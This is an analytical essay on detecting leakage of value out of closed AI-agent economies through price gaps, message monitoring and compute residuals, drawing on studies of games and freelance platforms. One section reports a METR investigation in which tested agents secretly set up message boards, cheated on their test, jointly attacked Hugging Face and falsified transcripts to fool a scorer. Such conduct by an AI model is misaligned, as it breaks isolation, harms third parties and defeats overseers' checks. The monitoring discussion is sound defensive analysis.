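| Good dearer inside | An hour of compute for 250 credits ($2.50) against $2.00 | Agents would rather buy outside, for which they need dollars |

The bottom row shows how to estimate what a credit is worth. If 250 credits buy the compute that $2.00 buys outside, a credit is worth $0.008 in compute, whatever the official rate. An operator can make the same calculation for data, storage and any other good priced both inside and outside. If most goods give a value near $0.008, the official rate overvalues the credit. If only compute does, the cause is probably in the market for compute. The calculation doesn't require any outside trade in credits, so an average over many goods could give a warning before any private sale, which makes it the better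 candidate for a leading signal, at least in theory.

The operator's selling price limits the premium on private trades, since nobody will knowingly pay a stranger $0.012 for a credit that the operator sells freely at $0.01. But an official selling price above the conversion rate gives users a reason to trade privately, even when there is no queue to convert. If the operator sold credits at $0.012 and converted them at $0.01, a private trade at $0.011 would suit both sides.

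### When crossing pays

Small gaps can last indefinitely because crossing the boundary costs something. Suppose that fees and the effort of finding a buyer take a share c of the price, and that there is a chance q of getting caught and losing the proceeds. On average, the seller keeps:

k = (1 − c) × (1 − q)

Buying a good inside and selling it outside pays only if k times the outside price exceeds the inside price. Trade in the other direction pays only if k times the inside price exceeds the outside price. Neither pays as long as:

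k < outside price ÷ inside price < 1/k

With c at 10% and q at 5%, k is 0.855. If an hour of compute costs 200 credits inside ($2.00 at the official rate), nobody gains by crossing when the outside price is between $1.71 and $2.34. A 20% gap in either direction is therefore reason for alarm, but a 10% gap is not.

The band is wider for small trades because a banned owner loses the whole account, whatever the size of the trade. If the account is worth $500, a 5% chance of losing it costs $25 on average. That wipes out the profit on a $50 deal but hardly matters on a $5,000 one, so large holders should be the first to cross.

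An owner can sell a credit privately or wait in the queue to convert it, so the length of the queue determines what discount the owner will accept. Suppose an owner considers each week of delay to cost 1% of the money. A credit that the gate will convert in w weeks is then worth $0.01 × 0.99^w today. A private sale at $0.008 brings in $0.00684 on average after costs and risk, so selling is better only if the owner expects to wait 38 weeks or more. With no queue, nobody should accept a discount. If credits sell at a 20% discount when the queue is two weeks long, the operator should suspect that the sellers cannot use the gate, perhaps because they stole the credits.

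A serious objection to these indicators is that making the boundary easier to cross narrows the band within which prices can differ, so the operator sees smaller gaps. If agents cut the total cost of crossing to 2%, compute priced at $2.00 inside could never stay below $1.96 or above about $2.04 outside for long, because traders would close any larger gap by moving value across. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent markets to high-frequency trading, where algorithms exploit small price differences faster than people can react. A shrinking gap could mean that owners no longer want to leave, or that they have become very good at leaving. The queue would shrink in both cases, because owners who had found a quicker route would also stop using the gate, and the pressure index would fall even during a large leak.

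A simulation could test how fast agents would find such a route. In *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a game economy in which language-model agents gather resources, message each other publicly and privately, and bargain over prices. The agents specialized in different roles, and prices moved broadly in line with supply and demand. Researchers could add an outside buyer who pays dollars and a gate with a limit, then record whether requests and prices move before the first private sale.

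### What outside prices did in online games

An operator can learn from an outside price only if it also has some idea of how much people trade at it. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, measured this for *Lineage*, a Korean game, using about 6 million transactions from 2015 and 2016. They mapped who traded with whom on one server each week and divided the players into communities. Some communities were star-shaped, with many accounts passing everything they earned to a few central ones. Professional currency sellers tend to organize themselves this way. The game company had banned 66% of the members of the large stars for using bots, compared with 10% in the main community of ordinary players.

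Lee and colleagues then counted trades between seller communities and ordinary players as real-money sales. These made up about 5% of all transactions on the server they studied, which they had chosen because such sales seemed most active there. They estimated that real-money sales across the whole game totaled $60 million a year, a quarter of its official revenue in 2014.

As a check, the researchers collected listings from the two websites that dominate this trade in Korea. The weekly number of suspected sales had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of listings, while other trades had almost no correlation with listings. Listings therefore account for less than a quarter of the week-to-week variation in suspected sales. They also overstate the volume sold. The typical suspected sale was about 40% of the size of the typical listing, because sellers post the most they are willing to sell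 and most customers buy only part of it. An operator who added up outside offers of credits would overestimate leakage in the same way.

*Old School RuneScape* has the best record of prices. Its publisher, Jagex, sells $6.99 "bonds" that players can resell for the game's gold, which gives the gold an official dollar price. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, compared that price with the prices of seven black-market sellers. A million gold pieces cost $4.17 on average through bonds and about $0.495 on the black market, 88% less.

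They explain the difference as a premium for risk, since buyers on the black market face scams and bans. That may well be part of the reason, but sellers with large numbers of bots can also produce gold very cheaply, and competition among them would push the price down toward that cost. Either way, a huge gap lasted for months without any sign of a crisis, so an operator can learn little from the size of a gap until it knows what is normal.

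Changes in the gap were no easier to interpret. The official price moved between $2.50 and $6.50 while the black-market price hardly moved, so the discount varied between roughly 80% and 92% almost entirely because of what honest players were willing to pay for bonds. An operator who treated every widening as a warning of illicit sales would mostly have been reacting to changes in honest demand. The flat black-market price would also distort the pressure index. Its standard deviation is so small that a change of a few cents would outweigh everything else in the index, just as small movements in a fixed exchange rate do.

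In December 2021 Jagex introduced a 1% tax on sales in the game's main market, which raised costs for black-market sellers. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues found no break in the price of illicit gold and inferred that the tax had not meaningfully affected the trade. This is a weak test because passing on the tax in full would add only half a cent to a price that already varied between $0.45 and $0.58 from seller to seller. They also had no data on quantities, and sales could double without moving the price if bots can produce more gold at the same cost.

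The black-market price did move in *EVE Online*, where the median price of a billion ISK rose from $22 in October 2012 to $23.92 in April 2014, according to The Nosy Gamer (2014). The blogger took the rise as a sign that CCP's bans were reducing supply, but an increase in the number of buyers would also have raised the price. Leakage would have fallen in the first case and risen in the second, and telling which happened would require a count like the one for *Lineage*.

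The same blog describes the official dollar price of ISK as a ceiling on the illicit price. When a PLEX costs more ISK, a player who buys PLEX with dollars gets more ISK for the money, and illicit sellers have to lower their prices to compete. By that logic, a rise in the PLEX price helps CCP fight leakage, but it can also hurt the company's business. In PC Gamer's *Why war is good for EVE Online's economy*, CCP's economist said the company had been "pretty worried" when the price passed 1.3 billion ISK, because players who pay for their subscriptions with PLEX might no longer be able to afford them.

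### Discounts that are not leaks

Fraud is the simplest explanation for a discount when owners are not impatient to leave. If one seller in five takes the money and never delivers, a sensible buyer will pay at most $0.008 for a credit worth $0.01. Fraud could therefore explain the entire 20% discount in the invented economy. An operator can check by making small test purchases and comparing only the prices of sellers who deliver.

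In a thin market, one desperate or dishonest seller can change the average. Suppose four outside offers are at $0.0095 and a new one appears at $0.002. The new offer raises the mean discount from 5% to 20%, while the median stays at 5%. The median of completed sales would be better still, if the operator can get it.

Enforcement can also move prices. EVE Echoes' *PLEX Abnormal Price Fluctuations Announcement* (2023) explains a sudden shortage of PLEX in the mobile version of *EVE*. The operator had suspended 96,000 accounts belonging to bot networks in February. Other networks then dumped their ISK to get out, and some speculated in PLEX. This is the operator's own account, and it suits the operator to blame the networks it was banning. If the account is right, a crackdown on leakage caused the price change, although the networks selling their ISK really were trying to take value out. The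 operator of an agent economy should mark its own ban waves on the price chart before looking for other causes.

Even smaller events can trigger speculation. The Nosy Gamer (2025), arguing that players have long treated PLEX as an investment, reports that its price rose 7.9% in one month of 2011 and 13% in the next. In July of that year, a post on the developers' blog set off speculative trading. Changes to the market can also interrupt the price record. In 2025 CCP moved PLEX trading to a single market for the whole game (*Global PLEX Market and Friction-Free Trade*), so prices from before and after the move may not be comparable.

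Shocks from outside are harder to classify. Eichengreen and Naef found that a weak dollar added to the pressure on European currencies in 1992–93, although the dollar was not part of the system. An agent economy would face similar pressure whenever the outside price of compute changed. If that price fell from $2.00 to $1.50 while the inside price stayed at 200 credits, a gap would open even though nothing inside had changed. Anyone who took the gap as a sign of trouble inside would be wrong about the cause, but could still be right to expect leakage, because agents would have a real reason to buy elsewhere.

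Promotions are more clearly harmless. CCP sometimes discounts PLEX for short periods, and a second article by EVE News 24 (2014) suggests that it may time these offers to calm price spikes. If the operator of the invented economy sold credits at 25% off for a week, private sellers would have to charge less than $0.0075 to attract buyers, which would look like a discount of more than 25% from the usual $0.01. The operator should compare outside prices with the price it was charging that day.

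Free credits have a longer-lasting effect. Prepaid credits for AI services, resold below their list price, would be a closer comparison for an agent economy than game gold, because the buyer wants computing in both cases. But the discount would depend heavily on where the credits came from. A start-up with an unused grant paid nothing for its credits and can profitably sell them at half price, and someone with stolen access keys can sell for even less. Only sales by owners who earned their credits and couldn't cash them out would be evidence about the gate. An operator who hands out free credits could make them nontransferable, or tag them in the ledger and exclude them from the calculation.

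## The case for watching messages and off-platform payment references

An owner who wants to sell 50,000 credits privately has to find a buyer, agree on a price and choose a way to pay, all of which takes communication. A price gap only gives owners a motive to sell, but an owner whose agent asks a trading partner whether it pays in dollars has begun to act. An operator who reads that message gets a warning before any value has moved, and may also learn the amount and price.

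This signal also seems well suited to an agent economy. Agents inside the boundary normally have to send each other text through systems that the operator runs, so the operator could in principle read all of it. By contrast, a truck driver and a customer can make a deal at the loading dock, where the platform can't monitor them.

The argument is strongest for the first deal between two parties. Once an owner and an outside firm have agreed on $0.007 per credit, they can repeat the sale every week without discussing it again. A week without suspicious messages might mean that nobody is leaking, or that everyone who wants a buyer already has one. Owners can also arrange sales by phone or email, which the operator never sees. And if an outside buyer posts a standing price that any agent can look up, the agents may have nothing to negotiate.

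### Three things to count

The most direct measure is the reference rate, the share of messages that contain an off-platform payment reference. An operator can also check the job records for signs of a private deal, such as two parties cancelling the job that brought them together or ceasing to trade with each other on the platform.

| Measure | Calculation | When it moves | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
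| Reference rate | Messages naming an outside payment route ÷ all messages | During search and agreement | The job itself involves invoices |
| Cancellations after contact | Jobs canceled after the two sides exchanged messages ÷ all assigned jobs | Once the two sides have agreed | The client changed plans |
| Lapse rate | Pairs with no trade for four weeks ÷ all pairs that used to trade | At least four weeks after the last trade | The work is finished |

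Cancellations and lapses mostly reveal work sold to outside customers. Only the rate at which messages refer to off-platform payment could reveal a private sale of credits disguised as a job.

### Why some leakage persists

An operator is unlikely to eliminate leakage, so treating every reference to outside payment as an alarm is unlikely to work. In Hagiu and Wright's (2024) model in *Marketplace Leakage*, buyers use a marketplace to find a seller, who then offers a lower price for dealing directly because a direct sale avoids the marketplace's fee. Buyers who find it least inconvenient to leave accept the offer and the others stay, so leakage is partial. According to the summary in Enache and Rhodes (2025), *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions*, the marketplace responds by moderating its fee, which reduces leakage without ending it.

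A stripped-down version with a fixed listed price shows how this works. Suppose the marketplace charges a fee f, the seller offers a discount d to anyone who deals directly, and the buyers' inconvenience costs are spread evenly between zero and S. A buyer accepts if the discount exceeds their own cost, so a share d ÷ S of buyers accept. The seller saves the fee but gives up the discount:

Seller's average gain per buyer = (f − d) × d ÷ S

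The gain is largest when the discount is half the fee, and a share f ÷ 2S of buyers then leave. With a fee of $15 and costs of up to $60, the seller offers $7.50 off and 12.5% of buyers leave. The marketplace earns about $13.13 per buyer. If it cut the fee to $5, only about 4% would leave, but it would earn only $4.79 per buyer. It therefore has good reason to tolerate some leakage.

The operator of an agent economy should therefore expect a steady level of references to outside payment, and a higher level after it raises a fee or tightens the conversion gate. In the simple version, doubling the fee doubles leakage, so a threshold set under the old fee would then be too low.

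Hagiu and Wright also analyze remedies, including offering better services to people who stay, limiting communication, and hiding sellers who divert too many buyers. But limiting communication also removes messages that could have provided early warning of leakage.

Enache and Rhodes extend the problem to parties who may want to trade more than once. In their model, the two sides can only meet through the platform, so only their second deal can move outside it. Some buyers want just one deal, while others take their second deal elsewhere because the fee exceeds the value of the platform's services. The platform's records show one deal and then nothing in both cases, so the lapse rate can't distinguish between them.

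### What happens when people trust each other or can talk freely

Economists usually call leakage from marketplaces "disintermediation", and they have had to infer it because they can't see the private deals. Gu and Zhu (2021), in *Trust and Disintermediation*, analyzed a randomized trial in which an online freelance marketplace showed some clients an additional satisfaction score for each freelancer. They estimated leakage from chats between clients and freelancers, using a list of suspicious phrases. Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, give examples from the list, including "avoid fees", "save 10%" and the name of the payment app Venmo.

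Clients became more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But once trust was high enough, the suspicious phrases also became more common, and the estimated leakage offset the revenue gained from better hiring. Enache and Rhodes report that high-quality freelancers worked 13% fewer hours on the platform. An agent economy with a good reputation system could have the same problem, since the ratings that help an agent find work inside the economy also give clients reason to trust it outside.

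The trial lasted less than four weeks, from February 13 to March 10, 2015. *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (Gu and Zhu, 2018) registered it three years after it ended, so the registration could not prevent Gu and Zhu from choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

In October 2017 China removed Skype from its app stores, which made it possible to test the effect of communication itself. *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2024) studied the effect on a large US freelance marketplace that took between 5% and 20% of what freelancers billed. Clients and freelancers there often used Skype to talk outside the marketplace's own chat. An earlier draft of the paper matched 862 freelancers in mainland China with 862 in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, where Skype still worked, and compared 7,538 of their jobs for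 US clients.

The marketplace's algorithm gave each sensitive word a weight and added up the weights in each message. A job's score was the highest total among its messages. People usually propose a private deal in only a few sentences, so this method can catch the proposal without letting a long, innocent conversation accumulate a high score. It would also suit agents, which can exchange hundreds of messages about one job.

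After the block, scores in mainland China fell by about 18% relative to the matched group. Hours and charges per job each rose by 26% to 34% (the draft's introduction and results section give different figures), which suggests people were finishing more of their work on the platform. Charges also rose on fixed-price jobs, where the two sides agree on the price in advance, so slower work without Skype might explain the longer hours but probably not all of the increase in charges.

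The fall in the score is weaker evidence than it looks. If "Skype" was one of the sensitive words, the score would have fallen simply because people stopped suggesting an app that no longer worked. Hours and charges don't depend on the word list. The score was above zero for 2,016 of the 7,538 jobs, or 27%. Nobody knows how many of those jobs moved off the platform, so the list might have caught a lot of leakage or raised many false alarms.

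In *Platform Leakage and Disintermediation Prevention* (2023), Chintagunta, Huang and colleagues hired contractors to pose as buyers and propose private deals to sellers, some through channels the platform could monitor and some through channels it could not. Leakage was up to 21.7 percentage points higher in the unmonitored channels. Offering larger savings on commission had no statistically significant effect on average.

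Sellers were most willing to leave where the platform could not monitor their communication. This is good evidence that communication matters, but it is a problem for operators who rely on reading messages. The off-platform references they count in the official channel may come mainly from careless or inexperienced users, and from the start of conversations that soon move elsewhere ("message me on Skype"). None of these researchers measured whether references rise before leakage does. The claim that references are a leading indicator still rests mainly on the reasoning that people have to talk before they can make a deal.

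### A new fee in 33 cities

Unlike the freelance studies, Xie and Zhu's *Platform Leakage* (2022) had a way to detect individual private deals without reading messages. It used data from Lalamove, a cargo delivery app where Zhu worked. Customers in China use the app to hire trucks and vans, and a driver usually calls or texts the customer after receiving a job.

In 2019 the app introduced a 15% commission in 33 cities at different times. Only drivers on the free plan paid it, so drivers who paid a monthly membership fee of ¥399 to ¥799 were a natural comparison group.

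Xie and Zhu classed a canceled job as a leak if the driver's phone had passed both the pickup point and the destination at around the agreed time and the customer had not completed a similar trip through the app. For drivers who paid the commission, the average cancellation rate rose from 23.57% to 28.54%, and the detected leakage rate rose from 3.92% to 7.87%. The leakage rate of exempt drivers showed no visible change.

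If both rates are shares of all assigned jobs, 10,000 jobs would break down like this:

| | Before the fee | After the fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled jobs | 2,357 | 2,854 | +497 |
| Detected leaks | 392 | 787 | +395 |
| Other cancellations | 1,965 | 2,067 | +102 |
| Leaks as a share of cancellations | 17% | 28% | |

Even after the fee, most cancellations were not leaks, but leaks made up about 79% of the increase in cancellations. An operator who saw cancellations jump by five points would be right to suspect leakage, but would be wrong in most cases if they accused everyone who canceled.

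This conclusion depends on the two rates having the same denominator, which Xie and Zhu never state outright. If the leakage rate were a share of canceled jobs, leaks would have risen only from 0.9% to 2.2% of all jobs and would explain about 27% of the increase in cancellations. Two things suggest that both rates are shares of assigned jobs. Xie and Zhu's statistical model treats leakage as a possible outcome of every match between a driver and a customer, canceled or not. They also report that when they plotted each city's rise in leakage against its rise in cancellations, the points scattered around the diagonal. The two rises were therefore similar in size, which would be unlikely if the denominators differed.

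A before-and-after comparison could also mistake a trend for an effect of the fee. To check, Xie and Zhu built a "synthetic control" for each city, a weighted average of cities with unchanged fees that had closely tracked it over the 28 days before the fee change. They then compared the two over the next 28 days. Their main text reports average increases of 3.2 points in leakage and 4.4 in cancellations, somewhat smaller than the raw rises. However, their appendix gives those numbers as the results for Beijing alone, and reports averages across the 33 cities of 4.00 and 5.17 points. Either way, leaks account for most of the rise in cancellations (73% on the first pair of figures and 77% on the second).

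The estimated rise in the cancellation rate varied more across cities than the rise in detected leakage, with standard deviations of 2.65 and 1.71 points. An operator with only one market could easily see a rise much larger or smaller than the average.

Before the fee, about 20% of jobs that did not leak ended in cancellation. Every detected leak was a cancellation by definition, so cancellations had a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.20, almost as good as that of the best currency indicator in the 1998 study. Five out of six cancellations were still false alarms, because fewer than 4% of jobs leaked.

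Some jobs leaked even before the fee, when drivers had no commission to avoid. Drivers on the free plan could take only two jobs a day through the app, and may have wanted to get around that limit. Some detected leaks could also have been errors. Xie and Zhu say their method agreed well with human judgments but give no error rate. A constant number of errors would inflate the levels before and after the fee equally and not affect the difference between them, which is another reason to trust the change more than the level.

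They also found that once drivers paid commission, expensive jobs leaked more than cheap ones, since the saving grew with the price. Customers received about half of the saved commission, the same split as in the simple model above. Jobs scheduled in advance leaked more than immediate ones, perhaps because the two sides had more time to bargain. Agents may need only seconds to bargain, so urgency would protect an agent economy less.

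Cancellations give very little warning of leaks. By the time a driver and customer cancel, they have already made their deal off the platform, and the truck may be on its way.

### Pairs that stop trading

Home cleaning looks especially prone to leakage. The cleaner and client meet in person, the client needs another cleaning within weeks, and the platform that Astashkina and colleagues studied took 20% to 40% of the price. According to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman. Or Do They?* (2024), the platform operated in Moscow, where people were used to hiring cleaners informally. An operator watching the lapse rate there would have been alarmed, because 90% of the 254,330 pairs of cleaner and home had only one cleaning.

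But location data from the cleaners' phones show that they rarely went back to a home outside official jobs. The app recorded their location about 57 times a day, often when they weren't working. On days with an official job, a cleaner came within 500 meters of the home 88% of the time. The figure was about 3% between official jobs and about 2% after the last one.

Astashkina and colleagues used this to set an upper limit on leakage. While a pair was active, the cleaner worked at the home on about one day in 24. After the last official job, secret cleanings with the app running took place on fewer than one day in 20,000, a rate at least 832 times lower. Some cleaners would have closed the app to avoid detection, but if at least a tenth of secret cleanings happened with it open, no more than one relationship in 83 ended in leakage. If nearly half happened with it open, the limit is one in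 391.

If an operator had treated every lapsed pair as a leak, at least 82 of every 83 alarms would have been false. The researchers acknowledge that this result depends on the assumption about the app. If every cheating cleaner closed it, the data would be uninformative.

Another group of researchers reached a very different conclusion about a European cleaning platform, according to Astashkina and colleagues' review. About 66% of clients left after a typical cleaning and 74% left after a cleaner's last one, so the group inferred that departing cleaners were taking clients with them. They estimated that the platform would host 24% more cleanings without leakage. But a bad experience could also make a cleaner and a client leave at the same time. The group tried to rule out such explanations but had no location data to settle the question.

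Even where leakage is likely, most departures may be ordinary. In Gu's draft, 224 of the 862 mainland Chinese freelancers still completed jobs after the Skype block made it harder to leave, compared with 171 in the matched group. That is a difference of 53 people, while 638 stopped despite the block. An agent economy would probably have even more lapses, because agents can compare thousands of partners and have no reason to be loyal to one.

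Reported leakage rates range from at most about 1% in Moscow to roughly 90% in a survey of a large freelance marketplace. Gu cites that survey, as do Xie and Zhu. An operator can't use another platform's rate as its own base rate, even if both platforms are in the same industry.

### An incident among AI agents

All of this evidence comes from people. The best-documented case of AI agents finding each other without permission occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the order of events.

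| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, evening | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main message board |
| Within a few hours | More than 50 agents have joined and sent over 1,000 messages |
| July 10 | Agents discuss access to Hugging Face on the board |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| July 13 | The period under investigation ends |

About 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began a little over two days after the communication did. Most of the attackers had first met on the board or joined it during the attack.

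The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked. They were not trying to move value across a boundary, and no money was involved. The incident is also a single case, so it supports only the narrower point that a large group of agents can make contact and talk for days before acting together.

For most of the first two days, the agents' messages were about other ways to cheat on the test, so an observer reading them would have known that something was wrong but not that Hugging Face was the target. Researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. The number of those boards that led to nothing is unknown, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate.

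Monitoring an official chat would not have helped either. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and had no approved channel, so a count of approved messages would have stayed at zero. The operator of an agent economy would have to look for contact in places that nobody intended for messages.

METR worked out the sequence afterwards, but it had to estimate the times of individual actions, and its data lacked a small share of the agents' communication. Another board was active about five hours before the main one, so dating the first contact from the main board would put it about five hours too late. An error of that size hardly matters in an incident that lasted days, but agents could complete many private sales in five hours.

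METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. An operator who plans to use messages as evidence should keep a copy that agents can't alter and check a sample against records from other systems.

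### Innocent messages and ordinary cancellations

Suppose the 10,000 agents in the invented economy send 2 million messages a week, of which 200 are proposals to pay outside the platform. A broad filter that looks for words such as "bank account" or "wallet" catches 80% of the proposals but also flags 0.5% of all other messages. It flags about 10,160 messages, of which 160 are proposals. If the number of proposals doubled, the number of flagged messages would rise by less than 2%, and the operator would probably not notice.

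A narrower filter might flag only messages that include an outside payment route, an amount, and a question or offer to the other party. Suppose it catches only 60% of genuine proposals but flags just 0.01% of other messages. It then flags about 320 messages, of which 120 are genuine. If proposals doubled, it would flag about 440. It misses more proposals than the broader filter but is far better at detecting a rise.

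Many innocent payment references come from the work itself. An agent that keeps a shop's accounts will write about bank transfers, and an agent that compares payment companies will name them. The operator can compare each message with the job description, or track the reference rate separately for each type of work, so that an increase in bookkeeping jobs isn't mistaken for an increase in leakage.

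Quoted text is a different problem because agents copy so much of it. If the operator's rules say "never accept payment by PayPal" and an agent includes the rules in every message, a filter could raise thousands of false alarms about an agent that is only reminding others of the rules. Forwarded emails and old conversations can cause false alarms too. Removing text that already appears elsewhere in the system would help, as would counting each pair of agents at most once a week.

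Test data can look more suspicious than a real proposal. A programmer's agent testing a checkout page may generate hundreds of invented card numbers, wallet addresses and payments. The operator could ask agents to label test data, but if labelled messages were exempt from review, agents could hide real addresses in them. It is safer to check whether the addresses exist and have ever received money.

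A language model could judge these cases better than a word list, but it costs more. METR used models to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and estimated that it spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits in six days. The models made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The agents' messages were also hard to understand without a lot of context. An operator whose gate converts $10,000 a week can't afford to read everything that carefully, and would have to use the model only on messages that a cheaper filter has already flagged.

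To detect leakage from cancellations, an operator needs a comparison group more than a better filter. Agents also cancel jobs when a client runs out of budget, a server fails or a cheaper offer arrives, and a single outage could cause more cancellations in an hour than leakage does in a month. Lalamove's commission-exempt drivers are a useful comparison group because an outage would affect exempt and paying drivers alike, but only paying drivers had a commission to avoid. An operator could raise a fee for a randomly chosen half of its agents and see whether cancellations rise only in that half.

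Xie and Zhu's second condition would also work for agents. A client whose agent canceled because of an outage still needs the job done, and will usually post it again or hire someone else on the platform. If the client does neither, someone may have done the work off the platform, or the client may have stopped needing it.

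## The case for watching compute and energy

An agent's owner can arrange a private job by phone and take payment through a bank, leaving no trace in the platform's messages or ledger. But an agent built on a language model still needs processor time to do the job, and if it runs on the platform's machines, the operator can measure that time without relying on the agent's reports. Compute use could therefore reveal work sold directly to outsiders, which the other signals easily miss.

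The meter is valuable because it is independent of the agents. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that software reads the usage counters on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models), so anyone who controls that software can invent readings or replay old ones. The concern there was a data center deceiving a regulator, whereas the operator of a closed agent economy owns the machines and wants accurate readings. The agents are more like the cloud tenants in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), who control their own programs but not the operating system or hardware underneath. The operator can therefore trust the counters unless an agent breaks out of its assigned environment.

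This signal measures only work done on the platform's machines. If an owner runs an agent on a home computer and uses the platform only for trading, the platform's meter doesn't record the agent's compute or energy use.

### Building the compute residual

The operator can calculate the compute residual from the meters and the ledger:

Compute residual = metered GPU-hours − sum of (recorded tasks of each type × expected GPU-hours per task)

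A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Suppose the ledger of the invented economy records these tasks in a week.

| Task type | Recorded tasks | Expected GPU-hours per task | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40,000 | 1.5 | 60,000 |
| Data cleaning | 200,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Short look-ups | 500,000 | 0.04 | 20,000 |
| All tasks | 740,000 | | 100,000 |

If the meters show 102,000 GPU-hours and the counted tasks account for 100,000, the residual is 2,000. The operator has to count tasks rather than compute purchases. An agent that buys ten hours with credits and uses them for an outside customer has paid its bill in full, so comparing the meters with the bills would not reveal the outside work.

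The hardest part is estimating the expected compute per task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each, and counted the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On average, an agent's largest run on a problem used about twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The agents also underestimated their own token use, and their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

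Forecasts based on past runs do somewhat better. Before one model started a software problem, the forecasting method *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) was off by an average of 144,000 tokens. Once the run was under way, its average error for the remaining tokens was 80,000. Across a set of tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the ranges forecast at the start should have contained 90% of the totals but contained only 82%.

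Large errors on single tasks mostly cancel out in a weekly total. Suppose the standard deviation of each task's compute equals its average. If the variations are independent, the total for all 740,000 tasks has a standard deviation of about 300 GPU-hours, or 0.3%. A much larger error must come from something that affects many tasks at once.

Changes in load are one such cause. *AgentStop* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks use measures such as tokens and running time rather than energy. An operator with token forecasts has to convert them into GPU-hours, and the conversion depends on how many requests the machines handle at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server with two GPUs produced 401 tokens a second at one request per second and 1,494 at 16 requests per second. A quiet week can therefore raise the compute used per task even if the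 agents do the same work.

### How long a small leak takes to show

Suppose the operator's weekly forecast has a standard error of 3,000 GPU-hours, and agents begin using 2,000 hours a week for outside customers. In the first week, the leak is only two-thirds of a standard error. Even without a leak, usage would exceed the forecast by at least 2,000 hours in about one week in four, so the operator has no reason to be suspicious.

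The operator can add up the residuals over several weeks. The leak grows in proportion to the number of weeks, n, but independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of n:

Leak in standard errors = (2,000 × n) ÷ (3,000 × √n)

After nine weeks, the leak totals 18,000 hours, twice the standard error of 9,000. How long it takes to reach that level depends heavily on the size of the leak.

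| Leak per week (GPU-hours) | Weeks to reach two standard errors | Total leaked by then (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 144 | 72,000 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 36,000 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 18,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |

A smaller leak costs more before the operator notices it. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, a leak of 2,000 GPU-hours a week uses $36,000 of compute in nine weeks, and the outside customers probably paid more than that for the work.

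The residual therefore gives no lead time for this leak. It starts to rise in the week the leak begins, but the operator can't distinguish the rise from forecasting error until two months later. In practice, the signal lags small leaks and at best coincides with large ones.

Even nine weeks is optimistic, because the accumulated leak then only equals the alarm threshold of two standard errors, and errors in the other direction will hide it half the time. It takes 21 weeks for the leak to reach three standard errors, which gives about an 84% chance of an alarm. The operator also doesn't know when the leak began. If the running total started nine weeks before the leak, it includes nine extra weeks of error, and the leak takes 15 weeks instead of nine to reach two standard errors.

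The errors may also be correlated from week to week. If half of each week's error carries over into the next, the wait grows to 26 weeks. A permanent error, such as an expected compute figure that is 2% too low, adds 2,000 hours to the residual every week, which looks exactly like the leak and becomes more convincing with each week of data.

Each weekly check of the total also adds another chance of a false alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) addressed this problem in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which looked for hidden training runs in simulated power data. They turned the evidence from each five-minute period into a number, multiplied the numbers together, and raised an alarm when the product exceeded 1,000. If the periods are independent, this keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the test runs. The best disguise hid the training in up to 73% of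 periods, but the test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. An operator could use the same method on weekly residuals, but would have far fewer data points.

### Ordinary reasons for using more compute

A model update can change how much compute thousands of tasks use overnight. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same software problems. If many owners switch models in the same week, the residual may jump even though the agents are selling the same things as before.

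Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues gave one model mathematical problems with its "thinking" mode on and off. With thinking on, it produced 21% more tokens per problem for one set and 75% more for a harder set. If agents that use 5% of the invented economy's compute switch to longer reasoning and need 40% more compute for each task, they will use an extra 2,000 GPU-hours a week, as much as the leak.

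Customers can also raise the residual by describing jobs less carefully. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that agents used 29.7% more tokens when they got a plain description of a software problem instead of a full specification. The ledger would list both versions as the same type of task.

Retries are harder to separate from leakage because a failed job may never produce a payment. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models also used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved, about 2 million more for Kimi-K2. If the ledger records only completed jobs, all the compute for failed ones ends up in the residual, so the operator should log every attempt.

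The operator could detect many of these changes by running the same few hundred test tasks every week with each popular model. If the test tasks need 3% more compute than last week, the expected figures should rise too. But the test tasks would not reveal that customers were writing worse descriptions or that agents were attempting harder jobs.

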